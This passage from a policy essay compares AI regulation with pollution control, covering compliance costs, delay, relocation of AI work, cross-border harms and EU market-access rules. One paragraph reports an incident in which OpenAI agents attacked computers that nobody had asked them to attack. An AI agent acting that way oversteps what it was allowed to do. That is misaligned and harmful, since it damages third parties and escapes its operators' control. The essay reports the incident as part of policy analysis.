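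A private agreement to slow down could also break competition law. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some kinds of coordination between companies would need government support. Governments can make such agreements with each other, but have mostly avoided binding ones. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023, but according to Abiri, its only binding commitment was to meet again.

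### What protection costs

Complying with regulation can take up a larger share of a small AI company's budget than of a smelter's. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 and add up to 17 percent to the cost of developing an affected system. American manufacturers spent 0.4 percent of sales on pollution control in 2005, and the industries with the highest costs spent about 3 percent. The comparison is rough because the European figures are upper estimates and the 17 percent is a share of development costs, not sales. €400,000 is only about half a percent of the cost of training a $100 million model.

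Delay probably hurts the largest developers more than the expense of compliance does. In Gan's model, a company that arrives six weeks behind two equal rivals has a 31 percent chance of winning the prize instead of 33 percent, and one that arrives a year late has a 17 percent chance. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they suggest that a leading AI company can absorb a short delay about as easily as most factories can absorb the cost of filters. A long delay looks more dangerous to an AI company than strict rules were to most smelters, which could lose some sales and stay in business.

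### How easily the work moves

AI knowledge is far easier to move than a smelter. A finished model is a file that can run in any data center with enough suitable chips. Researchers take their skills with them when they change employers. Developers made about two-thirds of the large general-purpose models released in 2023 openly available, and Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the internet that year.

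The computers are harder to move. The largest data centers cost billions of dollars and need enormous amounts of electricity, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. A developer probably would not abandon such a site over a modest rule, just as the owner of a billion-dollar paper mill would not. But a company with data centers in several countries could shift work between them without shipping any goods, much as American manufacturers with several plants shifted production under the Clean Air Act. Developers can also build new data centers elsewhere.

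On balance, AI development looks more likely than smelting to move abroad to avoid regulation, although nobody seems to have measured how many AI projects have moved because of safety rules. Even if no company leaves, a country can lose the benefit of its rules if a foreign developer builds the dangerous system that domestic developers held back.

### Who bears the harm

A government's incentive to regulate AI depends on where the harm falls. If software wrongly rejects job applicants, the victims live where employers use it, so their government has good reason to regulate it. The same is true of a smelter whose smoke stays nearby.

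Other harms reach people who have no connection with the developer. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei calls this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. It did minimal economic damage, but he fears that more capable agents with similar faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A government that relaxed its rules would bear only part of such harm, so on this point AI regulation seems more exposed to a race to the bottom than smelter regulation, and more like the regulation of carbon dioxide.

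AI developers have more reason to be careful than carbon emitters, because a catastrophe in Gan's model destroys the company responsible, while a steelworks suffers almost none of the warming its own emissions cause. The companies in the model still race, because each considers only part of the danger and the prize outweighs that part.

### Whether access to a large market can depend on the rules

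AI regulation seems less vulnerable to companies relocating than pollution limits on a smelter are. The EU's AI Act covers systems sold in the EU, and systems whose output people use there, wherever the developer is based. A company that wants European customers therefore cannot avoid the rules by moving to another country, and the heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue. California can regulate AI sold to its residents in the same way, which may be one reason states have been willing to act first. Like California's car standards, and unlike limits on a factory's smoke, these rules apply where a product is sold, so they could spread through the Brussels effect.

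Companies may still find ways around such rules. Yew and colleagues suggest that a developer could have a person approve an AI system's advice, then argue that the system is not autonomous enough for the Act to cover. It could also claim an exemption meant for research or open-source software. They point to seed producers who responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by altering plants with radiation and chemicals, which the rules did not cover.

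Restricting market access is a poor way to address dangers that arise before a product goes on sale. A regulator can test a finished chatbot but cannot tell from its answers whether the developer protected it from theft, or what earlier versions did inside the company. The EU's carbon border charge faces the same difficulty with steel, so it relies on verified records from the foreign plant. For AI, the closest equivalent would be evaluators inside the company. Anthropic has agreed to give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require this of every leading developer.

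Regulators in a large market could make such access a condition of sale, but only companies that want to sell there would have to agree. A developer with enough customers elsewhere could refuse, and so could a government building AI for its own military, since it would have no sales to lose.
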